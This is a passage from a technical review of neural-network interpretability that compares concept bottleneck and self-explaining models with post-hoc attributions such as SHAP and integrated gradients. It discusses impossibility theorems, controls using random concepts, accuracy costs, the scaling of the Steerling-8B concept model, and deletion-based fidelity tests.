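Concept methods can cover several depths too. An analyst can run TCAV, the method based on concept directions, on one layer after another of an unchanged network to get concept scores for its early, middle and late layers. Wang and colleagues, however, list TCAV as having only a single level.

The main difference is that a person can change levels that are built into the model. In a concept flow model, someone can correct "fur texture" at the step that chooses between "animal" and "vehicle", and the new branch probabilities carry through to the answer. The tree for "not very good" can't be edited this way because the standard model has no stored value for "very good", and the 1.9 depends on how the method divides each layer's output. Suppose a unit that turns negative totals into zero receives 2 from the group and −3 from everything else, so it outputs 0. One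 rule could assign 2 to the group and −2 to the rest, and another could assign 0 to each, and both would add up exactly to the unit's output.

Post-hoc levels, though, have the practical advantage of describing a model already in use, without retraining it or restricting what it can compute. Building the levels into a model also doesn't guarantee that each one contributes to the prediction, as the coarse half of HIL-CBM shows. A reader can test whether a level contributes by changing its concepts and recomputing the prediction.

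## What can be proved about each approach

With a linear concept layer, a reader can predict the result of changing a concept without recomputing anything. Suppose the model computes the score for class $y$ as

$$\ell_y = \sum_i w_{y,i}\,c_i + b_y$$

Changing the concept score $c_i$ by $\Delta$, with the other concept scores fixed, changes $\ell_y$ by exactly $w_{y,i}\,\Delta$. This follows from the formula for $\ell_y$, so it needs no experimental confirmation. In the blackbird example, lowering "red shoulder patch" from 0.90 to zero reduces $\ell_y$ by 3 × 0.90 = 2.7, as it would for any other photograph where that concept scores 0.90.

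The guarantee covers the class score but not the probability, which also depends on the other classes. Suppose the red patch contributes 2.7 to the "blackbird" score and nothing to the score of the only rival species. If the rival scores 2.5, removing the patch cuts the probability of "blackbird" from 88% to 33%. If the rival scores −5, the probability falls only from 99.99% to 99.9%. The guarantee also fails when the last step isn't linear. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray model, a three-layer network follows the concepts, so the effect of correcting one feature depends on the other nine.

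As with Steerling's split, every contribution would still be exact if someone swapped the names "red shoulder patch" and "curved beak". The formula also does not predict the effect of painting over the patch in the photograph, because it starts from the concept scores.

### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues propose a definition that keeps these issues apart. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

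1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the actual change in the output score and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ the predicted one, then $|\Delta\ell_y - \hat\Delta\ell_y| \le \xi$.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for changes of this kind.
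4. Interpretation: the names and descriptions are accurate accounts of what the variables encode.
5. Coverage: the variables in the explanation account for at least a fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The definition applies to one type of explanation and one set of changes at a time, so a model can satisfy it for its concepts and fail it for its input words. Someone also has to choose $\xi$ and $\zeta$, and any model satisfies agreement if $\xi$ is large enough.

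For a linear concept layer, nativeness and agreement follow from the architecture, with $\xi = 0$. Validity depends on the training and the size of the change. Koh and colleagues kept their corrections to bird attributes within the usual range of each score. A score ten times higher would also have the predicted effect, but the training data would have contained nothing like it. Researchers can measure coverage, which is complete if only concepts reach the output and lower if there is a side channel. Interpretation cannot be proved from the architecture. Even so, Madsen and colleagues cite concept bottleneck models as an example of inherent interpretability based only on nativeness and agreement.

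SelfExplain's explanation layers fail the first condition because the classifier doesn't use them. B-cos networks meet that condition. Their contributions add up exactly but hold only for the unaltered image, so the networks fail exact agreement for changes to pixels.

Attributions for standard models do surprisingly well on this list. They are assigned to pixels or words, which are certainly part of the computation and don't need invented names. With SHAP and integrated gradients, they also add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. But they can fail on agreement, because a word's attribution can differ from the effect of masking it, even when the baseline appeared in training. Suppose a score is $x_1 x_2$, where each $x$ is 1 if its word is present and 0 if a mask replaces it. With both words present, integrated gradients give each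 word 0.5, but masking either one lowers the score by 1. Steerling's trained mask therefore helps with validity but doesn't guarantee agreement.

### The impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some questions, these attributions can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline $\mu$:

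$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,f(X)$$

The baseline can be a single input, such as a black image, or a whole data set. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution that the feature's own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem is about what the model does when one feature changes by at most $\delta$. A rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the model's score. Someone who sees only the attribution has to decide between the two. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of being right about models in which the score rises, and sensitivity the same for models in which it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

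$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

for every possible way of reading the attribution. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is already the maximum.

A made-up example with one feature, income in tens of thousands, shows why. The applicant's income is 4, and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Score at 4 | Score at 4.5 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
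| A | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 3 |

Income has the same attribution in models A and B, but a raise helps the applicant under A and hurts under B. Models A and C treat this applicant exactly the same, yet their attributions differ because C gives a different score to someone with no income.

The general proof constructs such models. Given any behaviour near the applicant's income and any number $\phi$, it takes a model that behaves that way near that income and ignores every other feature. The two properties force the attribution for income to equal the model's output minus its baseline average. Part of the baseline lies further away, so changing the model's output there can make the attribution equal $\phi$. Doing this with the same $\phi$ for a rising score and a falling one gives two models that nobody can distinguish using the attribution.

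This result assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, and that the family of models is rich enough to include the bent functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption because they can represent any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't meet it, and these attributions work for them.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading models exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues also study random models from a much simpler family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$. For $n = 2$ and $a = 1$, take $x = 1$ and a baseline that is 0.77 or −0.77 with equal probability. The output at $x = 1$ is 0 and the baseline average is about 0.6, so the attribution is about −0.6. But the slope at $x = 1$ is +1, so raising $x$ a little raises the output. If $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution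 and the slope have opposite signs for about 30% of models. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50% for the family.

They also tested trained networks on eight tabular and image data sets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether the feature mattered and in which direction. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to random on images. The image result matters less because each feature was a single pixel, while a heat map is supposed to show that a larger region, such as a bird's wing, mattered.

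The theorem limits only what someone can infer from the attribution alone. They can still find the effect of a change in income by simply changing it and running the model again. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients for sufficiently small changes, since gradients don't depend on a distant baseline.

Being self-explaining does not exempt a network from the theorem. Steerling scores words with integrated gradients, and the theorem can still apply even though the model has learned what its mask token means, because the theorem allows any baseline outside the range of changes. It would apply to a small change in a word's vector, but not to replacing the word with the mask.

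A linear concept layer avoids this problem because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. Integrated gradients computed from the concept scores to the output, with a baseline of zero, give $w_{y,i}\,c_i$, the same numbers as the built-in explanation. The explanation is therefore exact because the last step is linear, whether it is built in or computed afterwards.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

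Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask a broader question: does an explanation of one prediction tell the reader anything substantial about the model? They start with all the functions the model could be. Seeing the prediction for an input $x_0$ rules out some of them and leaves a set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Seeing the explanation as well leaves a smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. They call the explanation informative only if the second set is also less complex:

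$$\text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < \text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

Rad is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If the remaining functions fit random labels as well as before, the reader has learned almost nothing about how the model treats other inputs.

By this standard, a gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. It fixes the slope at $x_0$ but does not limit how the function behaves even a short distance away. Counterfactual explanations, which give a changed input that would get a different decision, are also uninformative for differentiable functions. SHAP and anchors (simple rules meant to guarantee a prediction) are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

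These explanations become informative if the model is known to be simple enough. Gradients need small slopes and low curvature, counterfactuals need a limit on how fast the output can change, and SHAP and anchors need shallow trees. Alternatively, the explanation can cover more than one point. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that each extra thousand in income adds 0.3 to the score at the current income. The applicant can't tell from this what an extra five thousand would do. If the lender also guarantees that the rate stays between 0.2 and 0.4 over that range, the extra five thousand must add between 1 and 2 to the score.

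This is a demanding standard. A gradient still correctly describes the model at one point, which may be all a developer needs. But an applicant or an auditor usually wants to know about other incomes too. Günther and colleagues doubt that current post-hoc methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives some people a right to an explanation. Their results partly support Cynthia Rudin's call to stop explaining black boxes after the fact, though they don't rule out better post-hoc methods.

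These proofs cover only post-hoc explanations, but the same reasoning applies to any explanation that holds only at a single input. SENN's weights for one input may reveal little about its weights for another, because its stability penalty encourages the weights to change smoothly without guaranteeing that they do. A linear concept layer uses the same weights for every input, so a reader who has seen them knows the whole last step. The step from the photograph to the concept scores remains unexplained.

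### Random concepts can work as well as real ones

Knowing the last step is of little use if the concepts are meaningless, and a concept layer can be accurate even then. Suppose CLIP turns an image into a vector $z$ of length $d$, and the concept layer compares $z$ with $d$ concept vectors, which are the rows of a matrix $C$. The concept scores are $s = Cz$. If the concept vectors are random, $C$ is almost certainly invertible, so $z = C^{-1}s$. A linear classifier with weights $v$ then satisfies

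$$v^\top z = (v^\top C^{-1})\,s$$

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on the concept scores, and it makes the same predictions. So the layer doesn't restrict the information that reaches the output, whatever its units are called.

This result is the first half of a proposition by Wang and Paschke about their concept flow models, which replace the flat list with a tree. If the image vectors are linearly separable by class, a flat layer needs on the order of $d$ random concepts to keep them separable. A tree with $m$ branching points needs on the order of $m \times d$, because each branching point has its own concepts and needs on the order of $d$ of them. With $d = 512$ and $m = 20$, ignoring constant factors, that is 512 random concepts for the flat layer and 10,240 for the tree. The tree should therefore make it harder to reach high accuracy with meaningless concepts.

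The second half is less secure than the first. Wang and Paschke argue informally that random concepts can't separate the branches at any branching point efficiently because they aren't tailored to it. But separating animals from vehicles is much easier than separating every class from every other, so a branching point with that task may need far fewer than 512 random concepts.

The paper's CIFAR-10 experiment used random dictionary phrases as concepts and image vectors of length $d = 512$. A flat model reached 90% accuracy with 64 phrases, which suggests that having fewer than $d$ concepts does not prevent them from being meaningless. A tree with four branching points reached 76% with the same total. The results were more consistent with the factor $m$, since this tree, with 16 phrases at each branching point, was about as accurate as a flat model with 16 phrases in all.

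The ImageNet experiment used 1,000 concepts, well above 512. A flat model with random phrases classified 72.8% of the images correctly, and two flat models with real concepts got 73.1% and 72.9%, so the meaning of the concepts made practically no difference in the flat models. In the tree, real concepts raised accuracy from 69.6% to 72.9%.

That gap shows that the tree has less room for arbitrary concepts, which is an advantage, but the tree may still use its concepts in ways that don't match their names. One tree correctly recognised a weightlifting video of a "clean and jerk", but the concepts it activated most strongly at the first step included "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the word "clean" caused this.

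### Standard classifiers have a similar structure

Exact contributions aren't unique to self-explaining networks either. Many standard image classifiers turn a photograph into a grid of patch vectors $h_1, \dots, h_R$, average them, and multiply the average by a weight vector $c_j$ for each class. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, point out that the averaging can just as well come last:

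$$\ell_j = \Bigl(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} h_r\Bigr)\cdot c_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl(h_r \cdot c_j\bigr)$$

If four patches have products of 10, 2, 0 and −4 with the vector for "gull", the score is their average, 2, and the patches contribute 2.5, 0.5, 0 and −1. ProtoPNet similarly compares patches with stored prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore state as a theorem that these standard classifiers are self-explaining models with one prototype per class. The theorem applies only to classifiers that use average pooling followed by a single linear layer, as the widely used ResNet and DenseNet designs do.

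The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the weight vectors are useful prototypes. A prototype should resemble the examples it represents, and these vectors mostly don't. Their cosine similarity to images of their own class averaged only about 0.5 on three data sets, where 1 would mean the same direction. A weight vector indicates which side of a boundary its class lies on, and it can point in a direction far from the class's images.

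Boubekki and Clemmensen replaced the weights with the centres of clusters of training images from each class. The similarity rose to between 0.8 and 0.9, and accuracy on birds fell only from 79.1% to 78.6%. As with post-hoc bottlenecks, though, the result is a new classifier. Accuracy fell to 52.8% in a version that used the last three blocks of the network to give more detailed explanations.

The unchanged classifier satisfies the nativeness condition, and its patch contributions exactly predict the effect of editing a patch vector, but it lacks interpretation. "This patch resembles the gull vector" is hardly a reason for predicting a gull when the gull vector is just the classifier's own weights. The mathematics therefore can't separate self-explaining networks from standard ones. They differ in whether their units have meanings that people can use, which only experiments can settle.

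### A faithful explanation of an accurate model can still mislead about the world

Researchers often explain a model to learn about what it predicts, such as a disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this takes more than an accurate model and a faithful explanation. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests the model against how the disease works, so even perfect results on both would not show whether the model reaches its predictions by the process that produces the real outcomes.

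*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but still help the model predict it. Suppose a camera's reading of a bird's shoulder is the shoulder's true redness plus the brightness of the light. A second reading, from a grey wall, measures only the light. If the true redness is 5 and the brightness is 3, the readings are 8 and 3, and the best model subtracts the second from the first to get 5. An explanation that gives the wall reading a weight of −1 is faithful, because the model uses that reading. But it would be wrong to conclude that the wall reading indicates the bird's colour. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give weight to suppressor variables.

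Oh and Jin object to treating an explanation as proof of how something works, but not to using explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided that independent theory or evidence supports them.

This argument is about post-hoc explanations, but it also applies to self-explaining networks, because it already assumes that the explanation is perfectly faithful, and an exact linear concept layer provides no more than that. If "bright wall" were one of the concepts, the layer would give it a weight of −1 too. Human labels let us check whether a concept is present in an image, but not whether its weight reflects anything outside the model.

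Even without suppressors, the data may not determine the weights. Suppose that in every training photograph, "red shoulder patch" and "yellow edge" are either both present or both absent. Weights of 3 and 0 then give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 2, and each model's explanation is exact. Madsen and colleagues discuss this problem for post-hoc explanations, where equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations. They propose fixing the list of concepts in advance, so that different training runs at least use the same concepts, although their weights can still differ.

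## What built-in explanations cost in accuracy

Many researchers assume that a network with built-in explanations must predict less accurately than a standard one. History gives this some support, since concept-based systems for recognising faces and animals appeared in 2009 and networks trained directly on the final task soon outperformed them. Forcing a prediction through named concepts also limits the functions a network can compute, so the best remaining function can't fit the training data better than the best unrestricted one.

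Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants interpretable models wherever a decision seriously affects someone's life, and she denies that this usually means giving up accuracy. Her argument is that a finite data set rarely singles out one best model. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $L^*$ is the lowest achievable error, then all the models in the set

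$$\{f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}$$

are about equally good. Statisticians call this the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. That is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't prove that one exists, because the size of the set depends on the problem.

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences. On data like these, a short list of rules can predict rearrest about as well as a commercial risk score. Her case is therefore strongest on the kind of data where neural networks offer the least advantage. A single pixel means little on its own, so an interpretable image model has to learn meaningful features first. For images, Rudin relies mainly on prototype networks like ProtoPNet, which she helped to develop.

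### Concept layers against standard networks

Koh and colleagues compared their concept bottleneck models with a standard model of the same architecture, trained only on the final label. The table shows their results and the ImageNet results for Wang and Paschke's concept flow models. The bird and ImageNet figures are percentages of correct answers. The X-ray figures are typical errors in the arthritis grade, so lower is better.

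| Data set | Backbone | Concepts | Design | Concept model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Inception-v3 | 112 | Bottleneck, independent training | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Birds | Inception-v3 | 112 | Bottleneck, sequential training | 75.7% | 82.5% |
| Birds | Inception-v3 | 112 | Bottleneck, joint training | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Knee x-rays | ResNet-18 | 10 | Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 0.441 |
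| Knee x-rays | ResNet-18 | 10 | Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Knee x-rays | ResNet-18 | 10 | Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 1,000 | Flat list (two models) | 73.1%, 72.9% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 1,000 | Tree of concepts | 72.9% | 72.8% |

On the x-rays, using concepts didn't reduce accuracy and may have improved it, but this task is unusually favourable because radiologists use the same ten features when they assign the grade. On the birds, accuracy fell by between two and seven percentage points, depending on the training method. A standard network did almost exactly as well without the narrow layer (82.7%) as with it, so the models lost accuracy because the 112 numbers had to match the bird attributes. Joint training relaxes that requirement, and it recovered most of the loss. Some of the recovery may come from leakage, although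 the joint model's scores matched the attribute labels as well as the other two models' scores did.

The standard model is also at a disadvantage that the table doesn't show, because it is trained without the concept labels. Koh and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict the concepts as a side task, without using them for its final answer. It classified 83.8% of the birds correctly, so the joint bottleneck's accuracy gap widens from 2.4 points to 3.7 when both models are trained with the labels. On the x-rays, the side-task network had an error of 0.425, which is within the uncertainty of the best bottleneck's 0.418. Concept labels are therefore useful training data whether or not the model bases its final answer on the concepts. They help most when examples are scarce. The x-ray bottlenecks matched the standard model's accuracy with many fewer training images.

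In the ImageNet rows, the comparison model is instead a flat concept layer filled with 1,000 random phrases. It keeps practically all the information in CLIP's image vector, so it stands in for an unrestricted classifier. Against this baseline, neither the flat lists nor the tree lost any accuracy. However, the baseline is limited by CLIP's frozen vectors, so a standard network trained end to end on ImageNet might do better.

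### Whether more levels help or hurt

The tree in the table was as accurate as the flat lists, but Wang and Paschke also found that deeper trees lost accuracy when the total number of concepts stayed the same. Boubekki and Clemmensen's bird classifier lost about 26 points when they drew its explanations from several depths instead of one. Adding a level doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it does when the prediction has to pass through that level and the level discards useful information.

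The loss of accuracy varies widely between designs because they use concepts differently. In Hill and colleagues' Deep-HiCEM, information about apples reaches the output only through the "fruit" concept, so a poor "fruit" concept can undermine a good "apple" concept. In the hierarchical label-free model of Xie and colleagues, the fine classifier doesn't use the coarse concepts, so the coarse level can affect its accuracy only through their shared training.

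Comparisons with flat models rarely isolate the effect of the levels. MCPNet takes concepts from four depths, but it also replaces the last layer with a comparison of class profiles. Panousis and colleagues' coarse-to-fine model also gives CLIP separate patches as extra input, while a flat model gets only the whole image. Backbones differ too. CLIP was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so if a model built on it is more accurate than a network trained only on bird images, the difference can't be credited to the concepts.

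A more basic problem is that a model's list of concepts may be incomplete. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests concept models on artificial robots, which makes it possible to know exactly which concept a model lacks. None of the concept models outperformed a plain deep network, even after the concepts they had discovered were perfectly corrected. The vectors of a concept embedding model did contain the missing information, since a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar foot types could identify their foot shape with 99% accuracy. But a probe trained on the familiar robots was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The model had apparently encoded foot shape differently in the two groups, and it made little use of this information in its predictions.

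### The cost as language models grow

Madsen and colleagues tested whether adding concepts reduces accuracy more as scale increases. They compared an ordinary next-token language model, the diffusion model that Steerling-8B is based on, and a version of each with Steerling's concept module added. For each of these four families, they set four compute budgets, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and trained four to six model sizes at each budget. Smaller models trained on more text for the same budget. The budgets included the concept module's own operations, so the concept models got no extra compute.

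At a fixed budget $C$, a model that is too small can't learn enough, and one that is too large sees too little text. The loss is therefore roughly U-shaped in the number of parameters $P$, and Madsen and colleagues fit a parabola to it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\log P; C) = a(C)\,\bigl(\log P - \log P^*(C)\bigr)^2 + \mathcal{L}^*(C)$$

The bottom of the curve gives the best size, $P^*$, and the lowest loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$. They then fit a power law through the four lowest losses of each family:

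$$\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a_L\,C^{\alpha_L}$$

For next-token models, the exponent $\alpha_L$ was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them, so ten times more compute would reduce their loss by about 13% and 15%, respectively. For diffusion models, the exponent was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them.

Madsen and colleagues describe the difference as a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows. The evidence that the penalty doesn't grow is stronger than the evidence for a small, fixed offset. If two exponents differ, the gap between the two losses can't stay fixed. Taken literally, the fits imply that concept models catch up with their standard versions and eventually overtake them. Concept models also have a lower estimated loss with unlimited compute, 1.19 against 1.86 for next-token models, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It would be strange if adding a concept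 module and three extra training losses made a model so much better at predicting text.

Madsen and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation for the exponents, which is that the smallest concept models are unusually bad. The concept library is the same size in every model, and it makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest one. This handicap shrinks as the main network grows, which makes the curve look steeper than it should. The sweep gives no sign that the accuracy gap grows, but it can't show where the gap levels off.

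The paper also describes its compute range as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, a factor of about 50. The families without concepts stop at $10^{20}$ and those with concepts start at $10^{19}$, so they can be compared directly at equal compute only over a factor of about ten. Madsen and colleagues plot the losses in this range but do not give the gap as a number.

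Steerling-8B lies far beyond the sweep, at $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, nearly 250 times the largest budget. A fit with separate terms for model size and amount of text,

$$\mathcal{L} = E + \frac{A}{P^{m}} + \frac{B}{D^{n}}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ the loss left over with unlimited compute, predicted a loss of 2.61, and the real value was 2.72. The model therefore gave the correct token a probability about 10% lower than predicted, on a typical masked position. That is quite a good forecast over such a distance, and a straight power law missed by four times as much. But it forecasts a concept model from smaller concept models, which says nothing about how an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts would have done. That model would settle the question, and it is missing from the study.

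The concept module makes up only about 4% of the 8-billion-parameter model, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to be under 1% of the largest models, assuming the concept library stays the same size. But they also hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two vectors of length 4,096 in a model like Steerling, so a million of them would add about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now.

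### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times more training compute, rather than with a matched model. Guide Labs' earlier announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), compared the amount of training data instead and put the difference at 2 to 7 times. The table gives average benchmark scores before and after training to follow instructions.

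| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | Instruction-tuned, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers is based on their average, which is 57.8 for the base models. The base Steerling model trails OLMo 2 by nearly 16 points. After instruction tuning, Steerling scores 26% below the peer average of 45.4. This second comparison is closer to what users would experience, and calling that result "competitive" somewhat overstates it. The peers are also all fairly old.

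Among the base models, Steerling leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek largely because of its maths scores. After a second training run that included a lot of maths, it scored 44.4 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 13.1 for LLaMA2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek. Without the two maths benchmarks, Steerling averages 61.8 and the other two average about 64.

None of this isolates the effect of concepts on accuracy, because too many other things differ. Steerling had less compute than its peers, and its first run had problems unrelated to interpretability. The later stages of training hid too many tokens, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The second run repaired much of the damage. The peers' base-model scores come from their developers' reports, and most of their instruction-tuned scores come from the LLaDA paper, so the test conditions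 may differ. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of the scaling study or of Steerling's benchmark results.

With the residual in place, the output layer normally receives the same vector as in a model without concepts, so there is little reason to expect accuracy to fall. Removing the residual is a more informative test. In a small experiment, Madsen and colleagues trained a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone both with and without it. Without the residual, the model's loss was clearly higher throughout, and its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a passage fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its lead over chance. Forcing everything through concepts therefore reduced accuracy substantially, at least at this size, and Steerling avoids that drop by keeping the residual.

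### What the interpretability measures count

Madsen and colleagues also report that the models become easier to understand as they grow. They use four measures, and these are Steerling's values after each stage of training:

| Measure | Main run | Second run | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
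| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

In the sweep, all four improved with compute for both kinds of backbone. Larger models mainly got better at detecting concepts and at keeping named and unnamed concepts apart, while more text mainly improved alignment. No single split of a compute budget was best for everything.

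The concept loss is less impressive than it looks because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all absent from any given passage. If a passage has about 11 labels, as in the original tagging, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.003. The rise in independence loss after instruction tuning is a worse sign, because it means the unnamed concepts overlap more with the named ones. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and don't know what causes it.

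They also count the independence loss after the second run as a success, because their fit using compute alone had predicted 2.16. However, their other fit, which uses model size and amount of text separately and explains the sweep better, had predicted 0.62, less than half the actual value.

Concept contribution matters most here because it is meant to measure how much of a prediction the concepts explain. It compares the absolute sizes of the named, unnamed and residual terms, so concepts that cancel each other out still count in full. Suppose the named concepts contribute +4 to a score, the unnamed ones −3 and the residual +1. The score is 2 and half of it comes from the residual, but the concept contribution is (4 + 3)/(4 + 3 + 1), or 0.875. Steerling's value after the second run is almost exactly the same, although nothing suggests that its typical prediction resembles this example.

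The measure also counts unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues don't report the share from named concepts separately. Without it, readers can't tell whether named concepts explain most of a typical prediction or very little. The measure could be close to 1 even if unnamed concepts accounted for the entire prediction.

Guide Labs has since tried to interpret the unnamed concepts. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* gives each concept a coherence score computed from the model's representations. Named concepts mostly score between 0.35 and 0.45, and unnamed ones between 0.20 and 0.30, with considerable overlap. Guide Labs suggests that the gap reflects the lack of labels in training rather than a basic difference in quality. Some unnamed concepts probably do deserve a name, but it would be better to count them as explained only after someone has named them and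 checked the name.

### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

The Steerling experiments show that equally accurate models can differ in how meaningful their concepts are. Madsen and colleagues compared two training schedules, one that kept using the true concept labels half of the time and one that phased them out completely. The two models were equally good at predicting text and at the benchmarks. But alignment, which measures whether a concept favours words that fit its name, reached about 3.7 in one and stalled near 2.6 in the other, on a scale where 2 means that only a few of the words fit.

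The same pattern appears more clearly in image models. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions in post-hoc concept bottlenecks with random ones. As the number of random directions increased, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no concept layer. With the same number of directions, the learned concepts were only marginally more accurate. Wang and Paschke found much the same on ImageNet, where a flat layer of random phrases scored within half a point of the real concepts.

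This works because the last layer can unscramble random scores. Take an invented image vector with just two numbers, redness $r$ and size $s$. Two random "concepts" might score

$$c_1 = 2r + s, \qquad c_2 = r - s$$

Neither $c_1$ nor $c_2$ means anything in particular. But if the right score for a species is $3r$, the last layer can get it exactly by adding $c_1$ and $c_2$. Schmalwasser and colleagues looked into this explanation by measuring how closely the original activations could be rebuilt from the random scores.

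High accuracy is evidence for the concepts only if a random layer of the same size does clearly worse. Few comparisons in this literature include such a control. Low accuracy is more informative because it shows that the layer has lost something the task needs.

### Limiting the number of concepts

In the example, the prediction needed both of the random layer's concepts, whereas a real concept for redness would be enough on its own. If each prediction could use only one concept, the real one would still give $3r$, while either random one would mix in the size of the bird. Tight limits on the number of concepts should therefore make accuracy a better test of them, and they also make explanations short enough to read.

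How much accuracy a model loses when the number of concepts is limited depends on the task. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method for training a concept model to imitate a standard one without concept labels from people. It trains the last layer while dropping concepts from the end of an ordered list, so that the model relies mostly on the first concepts and a user can cut the list at any point. On three of its data sets (Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20), 27 concepts or fewer were enough for 90% of the model's full accuracy, and a few more raised this to 98%. If the full model classifies 95% of the images correctly, that means 85.5% and 93.1%. The method can also use more concepts for difficult images than for easy ones.

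*AnyBottle* reports matching or exceeding the standard model's accuracy on all six of its data sets, with far fewer concepts than earlier methods. This is the best recent evidence that a model can use a short list of concepts without losing accuracy. But Imagenette has only ten classes, chosen to be easy to tell apart, so 27 concepts is a long list for it. Telling 200 bird species apart is a harder test of a short list. The concepts also come from the method itself, so a good score with few of them does not show whether people would recognise them.

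Steerling uses at most 160 concepts for each token. Madsen and colleagues introduced the limit on unnamed concepts in the second training run, together with new data and a new masking schedule. Benchmark scores rose in that run, but the effect of the limit can't be separated from the effects of the other changes. It may well be small, because the residual takes over the contribution of any concept the limit removes, so the information still reaches the output.

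## Experiments that remove parts of the input

Deletion tests directly check whether an explanation identifies what the model relied on, which neither high accuracy nor a short list of concepts can show. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) describe them in *F-Fidelity* as the most widely used way to evaluate explanations. The tests don't require human judgments about which parts of the input should matter, and they work for both built-in and post-hoc explanations.

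### Removing the important parts, or everything else

Suppose an explanation highlights a part $r$ of the input $x$, and the model gives its predicted class $y$ the probability $p(y \mid x)$. Comprehensiveness is how far that probability falls without the highlighted part. Sufficiency is how far it falls when nothing else is left:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

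A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero. (The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low value means that the highlighted part is sufficient.)

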